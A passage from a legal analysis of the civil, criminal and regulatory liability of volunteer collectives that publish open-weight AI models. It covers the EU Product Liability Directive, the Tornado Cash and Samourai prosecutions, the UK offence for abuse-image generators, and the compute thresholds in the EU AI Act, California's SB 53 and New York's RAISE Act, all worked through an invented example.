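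Free and open-source software is excluded if its developers made and supplied it outside a commercial activity. Choi cites this as an example of the common view that liability should not burden a public good. Uploading a model to an open repository is not commercial by itself, and a nonprofit's releases are normally excluded. Charging a price is commercial, and so is requiring users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If the invented collective sold access to a hosted copy of its model, that service would probably lose the exclusion, and the group might have to argue about whether the free download was part of the same business.

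The directive's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, create a further difficulty for many AI collectives. They describe free software as software whose developers share the source code openly. A claimant could argue that weights published without the training code or data do not meet this description. How judges will apply the description to AI models is unknown.

A business that builds excluded software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software as well as in its own work. The firm therefore cannot escape the patient's claim by showing that the fault came from the collective's model. It could try to recover the money from the collective, but only under national law outside the directive, and the "as is" clause, which does not bind the patient, would probably hinder that claim.

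Someone who fine-tunes a model can also take on its manufacturer's responsibilities. Hacker and Holweg argue that this happens when the modification is substantial, and they would use the same test to decide who becomes the provider of a modified model under the EU AI Act. A hobbyist who modifies a model and gives it away may still benefit from the exclusion for non-commercial software.

The exclusion only prevents a claim under the directive. The patient could still sue B for negligence under national law, such as section 823 of the German Civil Code, which makes people liable for intentionally or carelessly injuring someone unlawfully.

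Whether the patient can use the new rules depends on the date and the country. If the firm placed its app on the market before 9 December 2026, the older rules apply, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether those covered software. A substantial later update may bring the app under the new rules. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft of a new Product Liability Act in September 2025. The patient's lawyers must check that the country's final act is in force, because a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. If the country is late, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may be able to claim compensation from the state.

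### Who is likely to pay the patient

In the invented example, the firm is the likeliest payer wherever the error arose.

| Source of the error (invented example) | Negligence claim in California | Product claim under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | The firm, if it failed to check the doses; B or C, if careless | The firm |
| The firm's changes to the model | The firm | The firm |
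| The app around the model | The firm | The firm |

The patient should find out early whether the firm has liability insurance, since a policy may still pay if the firm goes bankrupt. Other businesses might also have to pay. Under the EU directive, for instance, an importer can be liable for a product made by a manufacturer outside the Union. The firm's risk of being held liable also gives others practical leverage over how it uses the model.

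Suppose that the firm has no money or insurance, that a California jury blames it for 80% of the harm and B for 20%, and that the $1.5 million consists of $1.1 million for treatment and lost earnings and $400,000 for pain and suffering. In California, defendants are jointly liable for the financial losses, but each owes only their own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. The most the patient could demand from B is therefore:

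$1,100,000 + (20% × $400,000) = $1,180,000.

B could owe this much despite causing only a fifth of the harm. If the Volunteer Protection Act applies and B was merely careless, B owes nothing. The patient could still claim against the association for B's carelessness, but would recover at most the $180,000 in donations.

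## Prosecuting individual developers

The Volunteer Protection Act may spare B from paying the patient in the invented example, but it doesn't cover criminal misconduct. A prosecutor also doesn't have to settle whether the collective is an association or a partnership, because a criminal court can convict a maintainer based on the maintainer's own act and state of mind.

The prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the developer committed a criminal act, such as supplying an illegal file or moving stolen money, with the required state of mind, usually intent or knowledge. This is a much higher standard than in a civil claim. People who agree to commit a crime can be guilty of conspiracy, and someone who deliberately helps with another person's crime is an accomplice. Belonging to a group is not enough for either. If one developer knowingly uploaded an illegal model, a contributor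 who had corrected the documentation and knew nothing about the plan would not share that developer's guilt.

No developer appears to have faced charges just for publishing a general-purpose AI model. The closest cases concern cryptocurrency mixers, whose developers also wrote software that other people misused.

### Roman Storm

Roman Storm, one of the three founders of Tornado Cash, went on trial in New York in July 2025 on charges of conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. On 6 August, the jury convicted him on the last charge and deadlocked on the other two (DeFi Education Fund, *U.S. v. Storm*, 2026). Blockworks' *Roman Storm seeks acquittal in Tornado Cash trial* calls the sanctions result an acquittal, but the deadlock allows a retrial, which an acquittal would have ruled out.

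Before the trial began, prosecutors dropped the theory that Storm should have registered the business. They relied instead on a provision about transmitting money that the defendant knows comes from crime. That provision can apply even to a business that needs no licence, so the word "unlicensed" is a misleading description of the offence.

The IRS, whose investigators worked on the case, published the prosecutors' account in *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025). Storm and his co-founders wrote the core features, but they also paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service and took out more than $12 million in profits. According to the prosecutors, Storm knew of numerous thefts whose proceeds passed through the service. He kept it running even after the FBI publicly blamed one of them, the Ronin hack, on the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation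 under US sanctions.

Storm's lawyers replied that users always controlled their own money and that nobody could alter the smart contracts once they were running. In a motion for acquittal, they argued that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to help with it. This is right in principle, but it answers the charge only if Storm merely failed to intervene, and he also paid for infrastructure and promoted the service. His defence is stronger on the contracts, which would have kept working without him.

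Storm also complains of a double standard. Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company that helped the government build its case, had itself earned fees in 2022 as a Tornado Cash relayer, a service that helps users withdraw funds privately. The complaint about whom prosecutors choose to charge is reasonable, and it suggests that earning fees from a mixer is not by itself a crime, but it does not address what Storm knew.

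The conviction is not secure. Judge Katherine Polk Failla has said that the "stability of the verdict is very much in play". At a hearing on the acquittal motion in April 2026, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, one prosecutor caused a stir by implying that anyone whose funds were mixed with criminal funds might also be liable. That month, the defence also pointed the judge to a new Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who pirated music over its service. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported in August that the judge had still not ruled on the motion and had set a retrial on the two deadlocked charges for 26 April 2027. Those charges carry up to 40 years in prison, compared with five for the existing conviction.

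### Alexey Pertsev

A Dutch court had convicted another founder, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges relied more on the software's design than the American prosecutors did. According to the court's own summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), they considered that Tornado Cash itself carried out the laundering, as its founders had built it to do. Pertsev said the technology made it impossible for him to stop abuse, but the judges answered that he should have built in a way to stop it.

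The judges also found that he knew about the abuse. He was active in chat groups that discussed cryptocurrency thefts and deposits of the proceeds into Tornado Cash, and he kept developing the tool until his arrest in August 2022. When victims and investigators contacted him, he told them he could do nothing. In the judges' view, he had accepted the risk that criminals would use it.

The judges' reasoning about the design of Tornado Cash should worry people who publish open weights, because they also give up the power to stop misuse. But the judges combined that reasoning with evidence of what Pertsev knew, and they rejected his claim that Tornado Cash was a legitimate tool that criminals abused. A text model that people mostly use to summarise documents and write code is very different from Tornado Cash as the judges saw it.

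BijzonderStrafrecht.nl's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak* reports a criticism that the judgment did not adequately connect what Pertsev knew, and when he knew it, to his particular acts. The timing matters because learning of a theft in 2022 cannot make it a crime to have written code in 2019, though it could make it a crime to keep running the service or to add features that hide the proceeds better.

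Pertsev appealed within days, and by February 2025 he was out on bail, according to DL News' *Alexey Pertsev's lawyer says 'decentralised nature' of Tornado Cash should reverse his conviction*. L0la L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal* describes a later preparatory hearing from one attendee's recollections. The defence disputed the tracing of the stolen money and the evidence that criminals had used the Tornado Cash website. The website matters because the developers could change it, unlike the smart contracts. Prosecutors had said that most transactions went through it, but their evidence consisted of only 123 records from one relayer over one week. The appeal court had not announced a date for the full hearing when the DeFi Education Fund reported on a Dutch panel discussion of the case.

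### The Samourai Wallet developers

The case of Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill is a poor test of whether writing code can be a crime, because they openly sought criminal customers. Their bitcoin app, Samourai Wallet, had one service that mixed many users' transactions and another that added unnecessary transfers to make coins harder to trace. The app earned more than $6 million in fees. The IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025) quotes Hill telling a user of a darknet forum that Samourai was a "much better option" than a competitor to "clean dirty BTC". In a private message, Rodriguez described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin".

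Both men pleaded guilty to conspiring to operate a business that transmitted money they knew came from crime. In November 2025, the judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison, the maximum, and Hill to four, and fined each $250,000. She had also ordered them to forfeit $237.8 million, the total traceable criminal proceeds. The government accepted roughly $6.4 million, the fees Samourai had earned, to satisfy that order. Because they pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether an app can "transmit" money when its users keep their own keys.

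In all three cases, the service kept running after its developers learned of crimes. An AI collective that only uploads weights usually doesn't earn money from people's use of the model or see what they do with it. A collective that sells access to a hosted copy faces more risk because it has customers, collects fees and may have logs of requests. If it learns from those logs that a customer is using the model for fraud and continues to serve them, that is a new act, done with knowledge of the fraud.

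### The Justice Department's policy and the bills in Congress

In April 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers and other cryptocurrency services for their users' crimes or for unwitting breaches of regulations. That August, two weeks after the Storm verdict, Matthew Galeotti, acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He promised the department would not approve new charges under the provision used against Storm if the software was truly decentralised, did no more than automate transactions between users, and gave no third party custody and control of users' assets.

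A developer cannot rely on this policy as a defence in court, and a later administration could withdraw it. Galeotti's promise about the money transmitting offence also did not cover money laundering or sanctions violations, the charges on which prosecutors asked to retry Storm in March 2026.

A statute would be more dependable. The CLARITY Act, a broad bill on cryptocurrency markets, passed the House of Representatives 294 to 134 in July 2025. The House version would stop the government from treating developers as money transmitters if they do not control users' funds. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* mentions a separate bipartisan bill, introduced in February 2026, to protect developers from prosecution. As of 14 November 2026, it was uncertain whether the CLARITY Act would pass before January (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act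 Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). If it doesn't, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passes, a protection based on control of funds would do little for an AI model's publisher who is accused of some other crime.

### Offences aimed at a model's purpose

A legislature can avoid arguments about who ran a service by making it a crime to create or supply a certain kind of model. The UK government took this approach in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. Its offence covers making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Because the definition includes electronic information as well as programs, the offence can cover a file of weights, or the small add-on files that hobbyists use to make an image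 model draw a particular subject.

A prosecutor must prove what somebody made or adapted the model to do, but need not prove that anyone ever produced an image with it. The evidence might be the training images, the description on the download page or the developer's messages. English courts presume that a serious offence requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has clearly excluded that requirement. Someone who downloaded the model without realising what it was could therefore argue that they had no guilty mind, though the argument would be weak if the file's name made its purpose obvious.

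Safety testers need an exception because they may have to produce illegal images to find out whether a model can make them. In November 2025, the government proposed letting approved AI developers and child-protection organisations test models this way. A volunteer collective would have to get approval or ask an approved organisation to test its model.

Criminal offences do not normally apply to conduct from before they came into force, so a prosecutor has to check the date of each act. A person who possesses or supplies a model after the offence came into force may still be prosecuted, even if the model was uploaded earlier, because the possession or supply is a new act.

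English law already treats some ordinary software in a similar way. Under the Fraud Act 2006, it is a crime to make or supply an article knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud. A maintainer who fine-tuned a model to write phishing emails could be guilty of this without any law on AI. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 goes further and covers anyone who supplies a tool believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. It is harder to say whether this would cover a collective that releases a capable coding model.

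### When a model has many uses

A general-purpose model is not made for any particular crime, so a prosecutor would usually have to show that its developers were accomplices. Under American federal law, an accomplice must do something to help with a crime and intend it to succeed. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about aiding terrorism, the Supreme Court held that social media companies did not become liable merely by offering their services to everyone and doing too little to remove terrorists. Maintainers who publish a model for everyone could make a similar argument.

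England has a broader offence of assisting crime, for which it can be enough to believe that a crime will be committed and that one's act will help. This could be a problem for the maintainers of a popular model. If one download in 100,000 leads to a fraud and people download the model a million times, the maintainers could expect ten frauds without knowing anything about who would commit them. If that expectation were enough to make them guilty, the publisher of a widely used web browser would be guilty too. The statute partly addresses this with a defence for people who acted reasonably. That defence would do little to help C if C supplied a version without safeguards to a user who asked for it in order to defraud pensioners.

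So far, American prosecutors have pursued users. In 2024, they charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using the image model Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children. They did not charge the model's developers.

An offence based on purpose is easier to prove in a clear case, and the police can act before anyone uses the model. But the offence does not cover developers who were only careless about their data. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, a dataset of links to billions of images, included links to more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the German volunteer association, withdrew the dataset and later published a cleaned version. The discovery did not show that LAION had built the dataset to spread such images. If LAION had kept distributing the same links after the researchers identified them, its members would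 have found it much harder to deny knowing about the images.

### Is publishing code protected speech?

Developers often object that a law against publishing software is a law against speech. The argument became prominent in the United States in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it, and posting it online could count as export. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for about three years, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

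Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, challenged the licensing rules in court. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that they unlawfully restrained speech. The court withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the US Constitution's First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

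These cases support the view that publishing code can be speech, but they did not exempt it from regulation. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against a website that had published a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but held that the government could regulate what the program did when someone ran it.

Storm has also raised the First Amendment in his motion for acquittal. The DeFi Education Fund, supporting him, warned that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse. This is an exaggeration, because the government would still have to prove that the developer knew about the criminal money and ran a business that transmitted it. The worry that prosecutions will deter lawful work is more persuasive. André Omietanski,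 general counsel of the blockchain company Aztec Labs, predicted that ambitious developers would avoid setting up in the Netherlands or anywhere else in the EU. He has an interest in the outcome, but volunteers with no legal budget have at least as much reason to be cautious.

Model weights probably have a weaker claim to protection than source code, since people cannot read billions of numbers to learn how something works. But researchers study and modify weights, and they need the files to check one another's results. A narrow offence that requires a criminal purpose interferes with this work much less than a general ban on publication would. Even a narrow offence could meet resistance in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that Congress could not ban computer-generated images of child sexual abuse that were not obscene and involved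 no real child. An American version of the UK offence might therefore have to cover fewer models.

### Is anyone in the invented collective a criminal?

Suppose B carelessly included a table of wrong doses in the training data and C uploaded the model without knowing about the table. This may be enough for a civil claim, but in California or England it would not normally be a crime. Negligence is criminal only where a specific offence makes it so. For example, both places punish extreme carelessness that causes a death, but here the patient survived.

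The answer could be different in Germany, where section 229 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to injure someone through negligence. The penalty is a fine or up to three years in prison. A prosecutor would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that B's carelessness caused the wrong dose, which would be difficult if the firm had changed the model.

Changing the facts of the invented example shows what would make a prosecution more likely in England.

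| Changed fact (invented example) | Possible offence in England |
|---|---|
| B ignored three reports of dangerous doses, and the patient survived | Probably none |
| B ignored an obvious risk of death, and the patient died | Gross negligence manslaughter |
| B planted wrong doses in order to injure people seriously, and the patient suffered serious harm | Causing grievous bodily harm with intent |
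| C uploaded an image model that C had adapted to make child sexual abuse images | The image-generator offence, if in force at the time |

A is the easiest maintainer for the police to find, but a court could not convict A for what B or C did unless A joined in or deliberately helped.

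## Checking whether AI statutes bind the group

A maintainer who has committed no crime, and whose model has injured nobody, may still have duties under an AI statute. The main statutes are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They require certain developers to document their models, assess risks or report incidents, and public authorities enforce them. The patient in the invented example would not receive compensation under these statutes, but if a statute covers the collective, a regulator could use it to demand information from the group or to have the model corrected.

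The EU's AI Act is the AI statute most likely to bind the group. Its rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and only the European Commission can enforce them, through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the rules, and it bases its enforcement on them. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

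### Is it a general-purpose model?

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Nobody could list them all, so the Commission uses training computation as an indicator. A model is probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The indicator can be wrong. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually capable model below the threshold may be.

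The Commission accepts the rule of thumb used for the invented example, 6 × parameters × tokens, for large language models of the standard design.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation | Share of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 8 billion | 3 trillion | 1.44 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.4% |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.8% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 0.26% |

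The last column matters for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The invented model and Pluralis-8B are about the same size, but only the invented model exceeds 10²³ FLOP, because its developers trained it on six times as much text. The Commission allows a 30% error in these estimates. Even if the invented model's true figure were 30% lower, it would be 1.008 × 10²³ FLOP, still just over the threshold.

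A group that has lost count of its tokens can estimate the total from its hardware instead:

computation = number of GPUs × seconds of use × peak speed × average utilisation.

An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, the invented model would have needed about 81,000 GPU-hours, or 100 GPUs running for 34 days. An investigator could check this against the cloud bills. A permissionless run may leave no bills because the participants bring their own machines. The investigator would then have to rely on the parameter and token counts, which the organisers often publish.

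The Commission first proposed a lower threshold. It raised the figure after deciding that several smaller models in its sample, which academic groups and research nonprofits had trained purely for research, did not represent what the Act should cover. This will reassure small collectives, but it does not exempt a nonprofit whose model exceeds the new threshold.

### Who is the provider?

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or pays or asks someone else to develop it, and then places it on the market under their own name or trademark. Under the Act's definition, this can be an individual, a company, a public authority or any "other body". The provider can be based anywhere. If someone develops a model and uploads it to another company's repository, the provider is the developer, not the host.

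Under paragraph 51 of the guidelines, if a collaborative or consortium has different people or organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market, the provider is "usually the coordinator". The collaborative or consortium itself might instead be the provider, and the Commission will decide case by case.

The words "other body" seem wide enough to include an unregistered group, though the Act does not define them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is stricter and requires an open-source software steward to be a legal person. But an unregistered group named as the provider would still not be easy to fine. Under the EU treaties, the Commission collects a fine through the civil procedure of the country where the debtor or its property is. The national court might then have to decide who holds the group's money and whether its members owe the debt.

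Covenant-72B is a simple case because Covenant AI organised the training and published the model. BLOOM, the BigScience workshop's model, is a less clear case because the working groups decided by consensus. The Commission might start with Hugging Face, which helped to set up the workshop. That case is less urgent because providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

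The invented collective has no obvious coordinator, because fifteen people vote and three can publish. The Commission could treat the maintainers as joint coordinators or the whole group as the provider, and in either case it would probably write to A. If A also scheduled the meetings and assigned the work, A alone might be the coordinator, even though B chose the data and C uploaded the file. The Commission's approach gives it someone to contact, but it could also discourage volunteers from organising the group.

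### Is a free release a commercial activity?

A provider places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there in the course of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. A company that gives away a model to attract customers for its cloud service is plainly acting commercially. The Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, but adds that its examples depend on the Act's definitions. A volunteer group can therefore still argue that its upload was not commercial.

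The guidelines refer to the Commission's *Blue Guide* on EU product rules for the general meaning of these terms. Under that guide, a nonprofit can engage in commercial activity, and whether it does depends on how regularly it supplies products, what they are and what it intends. Occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists normally do not count as commercial activity. An annual release of a model that businesses use is harder to describe as occasional than one student's experiment.

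Donations that only cover the cost of a training run suggest that the group is not commercial. Under the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, accepting donations without intending to make a profit does not count as commercial activity, and a court might interpret the AI Act in the same way. Research grants are similar. But if a company pays the group to build a model that the company needs, the arrangement looks like an ordinary contract for services, even if the group later publishes the model.

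Tokens paid to the people who supply computing power are an expense and prove little about the group's purpose. Tokens that the organisers receive matter more if they become more valuable as people use the model. A Bittensor subnet owner who receives a fixed share of new tokens has a commercial interest in a popular release, even though the download is free.

The hypothetical collective is funded by donations, so it has a fairly good argument that it never placed its model on the market. But no EU court appears to have decided this question for an AI model, and the integrator's app complicates the argument. The Commission says that a model first supplied outside the EU enters the EU market when another business sells a product containing it there, and that the original developer is then normally the provider. It's doubtful that the integrator's commercial activity could substitute for the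 collective's own, because the Act's definition requires the provider to place the model on the market.

A developer outside the EU can avoid this result by clearly and unequivocally excluding the model's use and distribution in the EU. If a firm builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that firm becomes the model's provider. Such an exclusion would suit the invented collective, but it's hardly compatible with an open-source licence, which must let people use and redistribute the model freely. Stating the exclusion in the documentation might not be unequivocal enough if people in the EU could still download the model.

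### What the open-source exemption lifts

Even if the collective is a provider, the Act exempts some open releases from part of the rules.

| Duty | Qualifying open release | Open release with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Lifted | Applies |
| Give documentation to businesses that integrate the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Lifted | Applies |
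| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and tampering | Does not apply | Applies |

The Commission keeps the copyright policy and summary requirements because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal its training data. Mozilla's findings on open releases support this. Both duties are fairly light, so a collective may find it easier to comply than to argue about whether it engages in commercial activity.

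To qualify, the group must publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. If the group qualifies, the firm in the example loses its right to receive documentation, but it should find much of what it needs on the download page. If the maintainers knew that their model was unreliable on doses and didn't publish this, the Commission could question whether they qualified. The patient's lawyers could also use the omission as evidence of carelessness.

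The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires users to buy a separate licence once they exceed a certain number of customers. Atkinson's proposed research exemption, by contrast, would require a ban on commercial use. The Commission does allow proportionate safety restrictions, so a licence that forbade using the model to design weapons would probably still qualify.

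### What ends the exemption

The exemption does not cover a model that the provider monetises. Monetisation includes charging businesses for a model that academics can use for free, or making people buy support to get access. A provider that makes the model available only on its own website loses the exemption if it charges for access or shows visitors paid advertisements. Requiring users' personal data also counts as monetisation, unless the provider uses the data only to keep the model secure and gains nothing commercially.

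Optional paid services do not count as monetisation as long as the free model remains fully usable. The hypothetical collective could therefore sell access to a hosted copy alongside the free download and keep the exemption, although the sales would make it harder for the collective to deny that it engages in commercial activity. Under the Product Liability Directive, however, the hosted service would probably lose its protection.

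The provider of a split model of the kind Pluralis wants to build could not use the exemption, even if people could use the model freely, because nobody could publish its weights.

A model also loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and the Commission can designate a model below that level if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

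Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of 10²⁵ FLOP. A model of the same size would reach the threshold after training on about 23 trillion tokens:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 72.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹³ tokens.

This amount of text is not unusual, since the guidelines include two much smaller models trained on 36 trillion tokens each. But a collective lacks the necessary computing power, which is roughly 21 times what the Covenant run used.

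Merging and distillation make the total training computation harder to judge. Developers who merge several models must count the computation used to train each one, but those who use distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, do not have to count the larger model's original training. A collective could therefore use distillation to produce a fairly capable model while staying far below 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could still designate such a model, but it would first have to notice it.

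A volunteer group would find it very hard to meet the duties for systemic risk. These duties last as long as the model is in use, even as maintainers leave and donations run out. The provider also has to keep assessing risks that depend partly on how strangers modify the model. A company has some of these problems too, but it can assign the work to an employee.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

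Someone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the invented model, that is:

1.44 × 10²³ ÷ 3 = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.

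For a model with 8 billion parameters, this means another trillion tokens of training. If the invented firm fine-tuned the model on 50 million tokens of medical text, it would have used 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or one sixty-thousandth of the original total, so it would not normally become the model's provider. It may still have duties as the provider of the app, which the Act regulates separately as an AI system.

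A modifier may not know how much computation went into training the original model, especially if the developers are anonymous. If the modifier cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP for ordinary models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk. A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the data it added.

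The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet this test. It argues that a proportional threshold treats large and small models fairly, because the same modification takes more computation on a large model. The threshold is also easy to apply, but it is a poor way to find dangerous changes, because someone can strip a model of its safeguards with very little computation. The Commission could still treat that person as a provider, since the threshold is only indicative and a change in systemic risk can be enough by itself, but the person would have had little warning.

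The test may also miss gradual changes. Suppose three groups in succession each add training equal to 20% of the original computation. The final model has had 60% more training than the original, but no group has added more than a third. The original provider did not make these changes, and none of the modifiers would clearly have become the new provider.

### Fining a body with no turnover

The maximum fine for the provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount is the higher one until turnover reaches:

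€15 million ÷ 3% = €500 million.

A collective with no turnover therefore faces the same €15 million maximum fine as a company that sells €400 million a year. If the maximum were simply 3% of turnover, the collective could not be fined at all. But the Commission must also consider how serious the breach was and whether the fine is proportionate, so it would struggle to justify a fine near the maximum against volunteers who had failed to publish a summary of their data.

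Who would pay a fine also depends on whether the Commission treats the collective or its coordinator as the provider. If it fined the invented collective, it might recover no more than the $180,000 in donations. If it decided that A was the coordinator and therefore the provider, A's savings would be at risk for the whole group's failure. The Commission could reduce this unfairness by setting a small fine, but the guidelines do not commit it to doing so.

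The Commission's other powers are likely to be more useful against a collective. It can demand information, evaluate the model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or recall the model. If the weights are open, the Commission could download the model and test it without anyone's cooperation. A recall, however, could realistically cover only the official copy.

### The Commission's first requests

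The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers before the AI Office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler also reports that the office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that use other developers' models.

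Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that week that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security, outside evaluators and how they monitor use. The Commission also asked more than 30 AI companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, these companies had not published the form on their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

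These questions concern the two duties that the open-source exemption leaves in place, so a collective could receive the same letter. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and it's unclear whether any was a nonprofit or a volunteer group. If a provider ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the provider for not answering. This works against a company with an office, but a fine against a pseudonymous group might be as hard to collect as the CFTC's penalty against Ooki DAO.

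So far, the Commission has concentrated on the largest developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Several civil society groups wanted it to use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model.

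The AI Office is short of staff, which makes it less likely to investigate a small collective. Just before enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. The nonprofit Pour Demain recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The AI Office will therefore probably learn about a problem in a volunteer project from someone else. A business that builds a model into its own product has a right to file a formal complaint against the model's provider, so the invented firm could report the collective.

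### California and New York

The American state laws cover far larger models. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, reports the same threshold in the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The invented collective would have needed almost 700 times as much computation to reach this threshold, and Covenant AI about 208 times as much.

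The New York legislature originally wrote a much stricter law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's and California's laws are now similar on most points that matter to a collective.

| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
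|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developer | A person who trained a frontier model or began to | A person who trained a frontier model |
| Computation | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Annual revenue that triggers the heaviest duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |

It is less clear whether an unregistered group is a "person". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not list the word among the bill's definitions. A court would probably include associations, since California already lets people sue them by name. The New York State Senate's text of the 2025 bill explicitly counted any "group of persons acting in concert" as a person, but lawmakers later repealed that version of the article and replaced it with one modelled on California's, so a regulator should not rely on the old definition.

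To be a developer under SB 53, a person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Someone who lends eight GPUs to a permissionless training run would supply only a small part of the total, so they would probably not be a developer. An organiser who directed the whole run probably would be, even if other people owned the machines. If nobody organised it, each participant could argue that they had used too little computing power to qualify. No permissionless run appears to have come close to the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

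The same requirement exempts people who fine-tune someone else's frontier model, because they do not use that much computing power themselves. In New York, companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers either, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

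### Duties below $500 million

A collective that crossed the computation threshold would almost certainly avoid the heaviest duties, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In California, these large developers must publish and follow a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. New York also requires them to file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it every two years, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).

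California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. A wealthy donor's revenue would not count if the donor had no control over the group. If a technology company with $2 billion in revenue secretly controlled a collective, the collective would be a large developer. It is unclear whether a court would count newly issued tokens as revenue, because a network creates them instead of earning them from customers.

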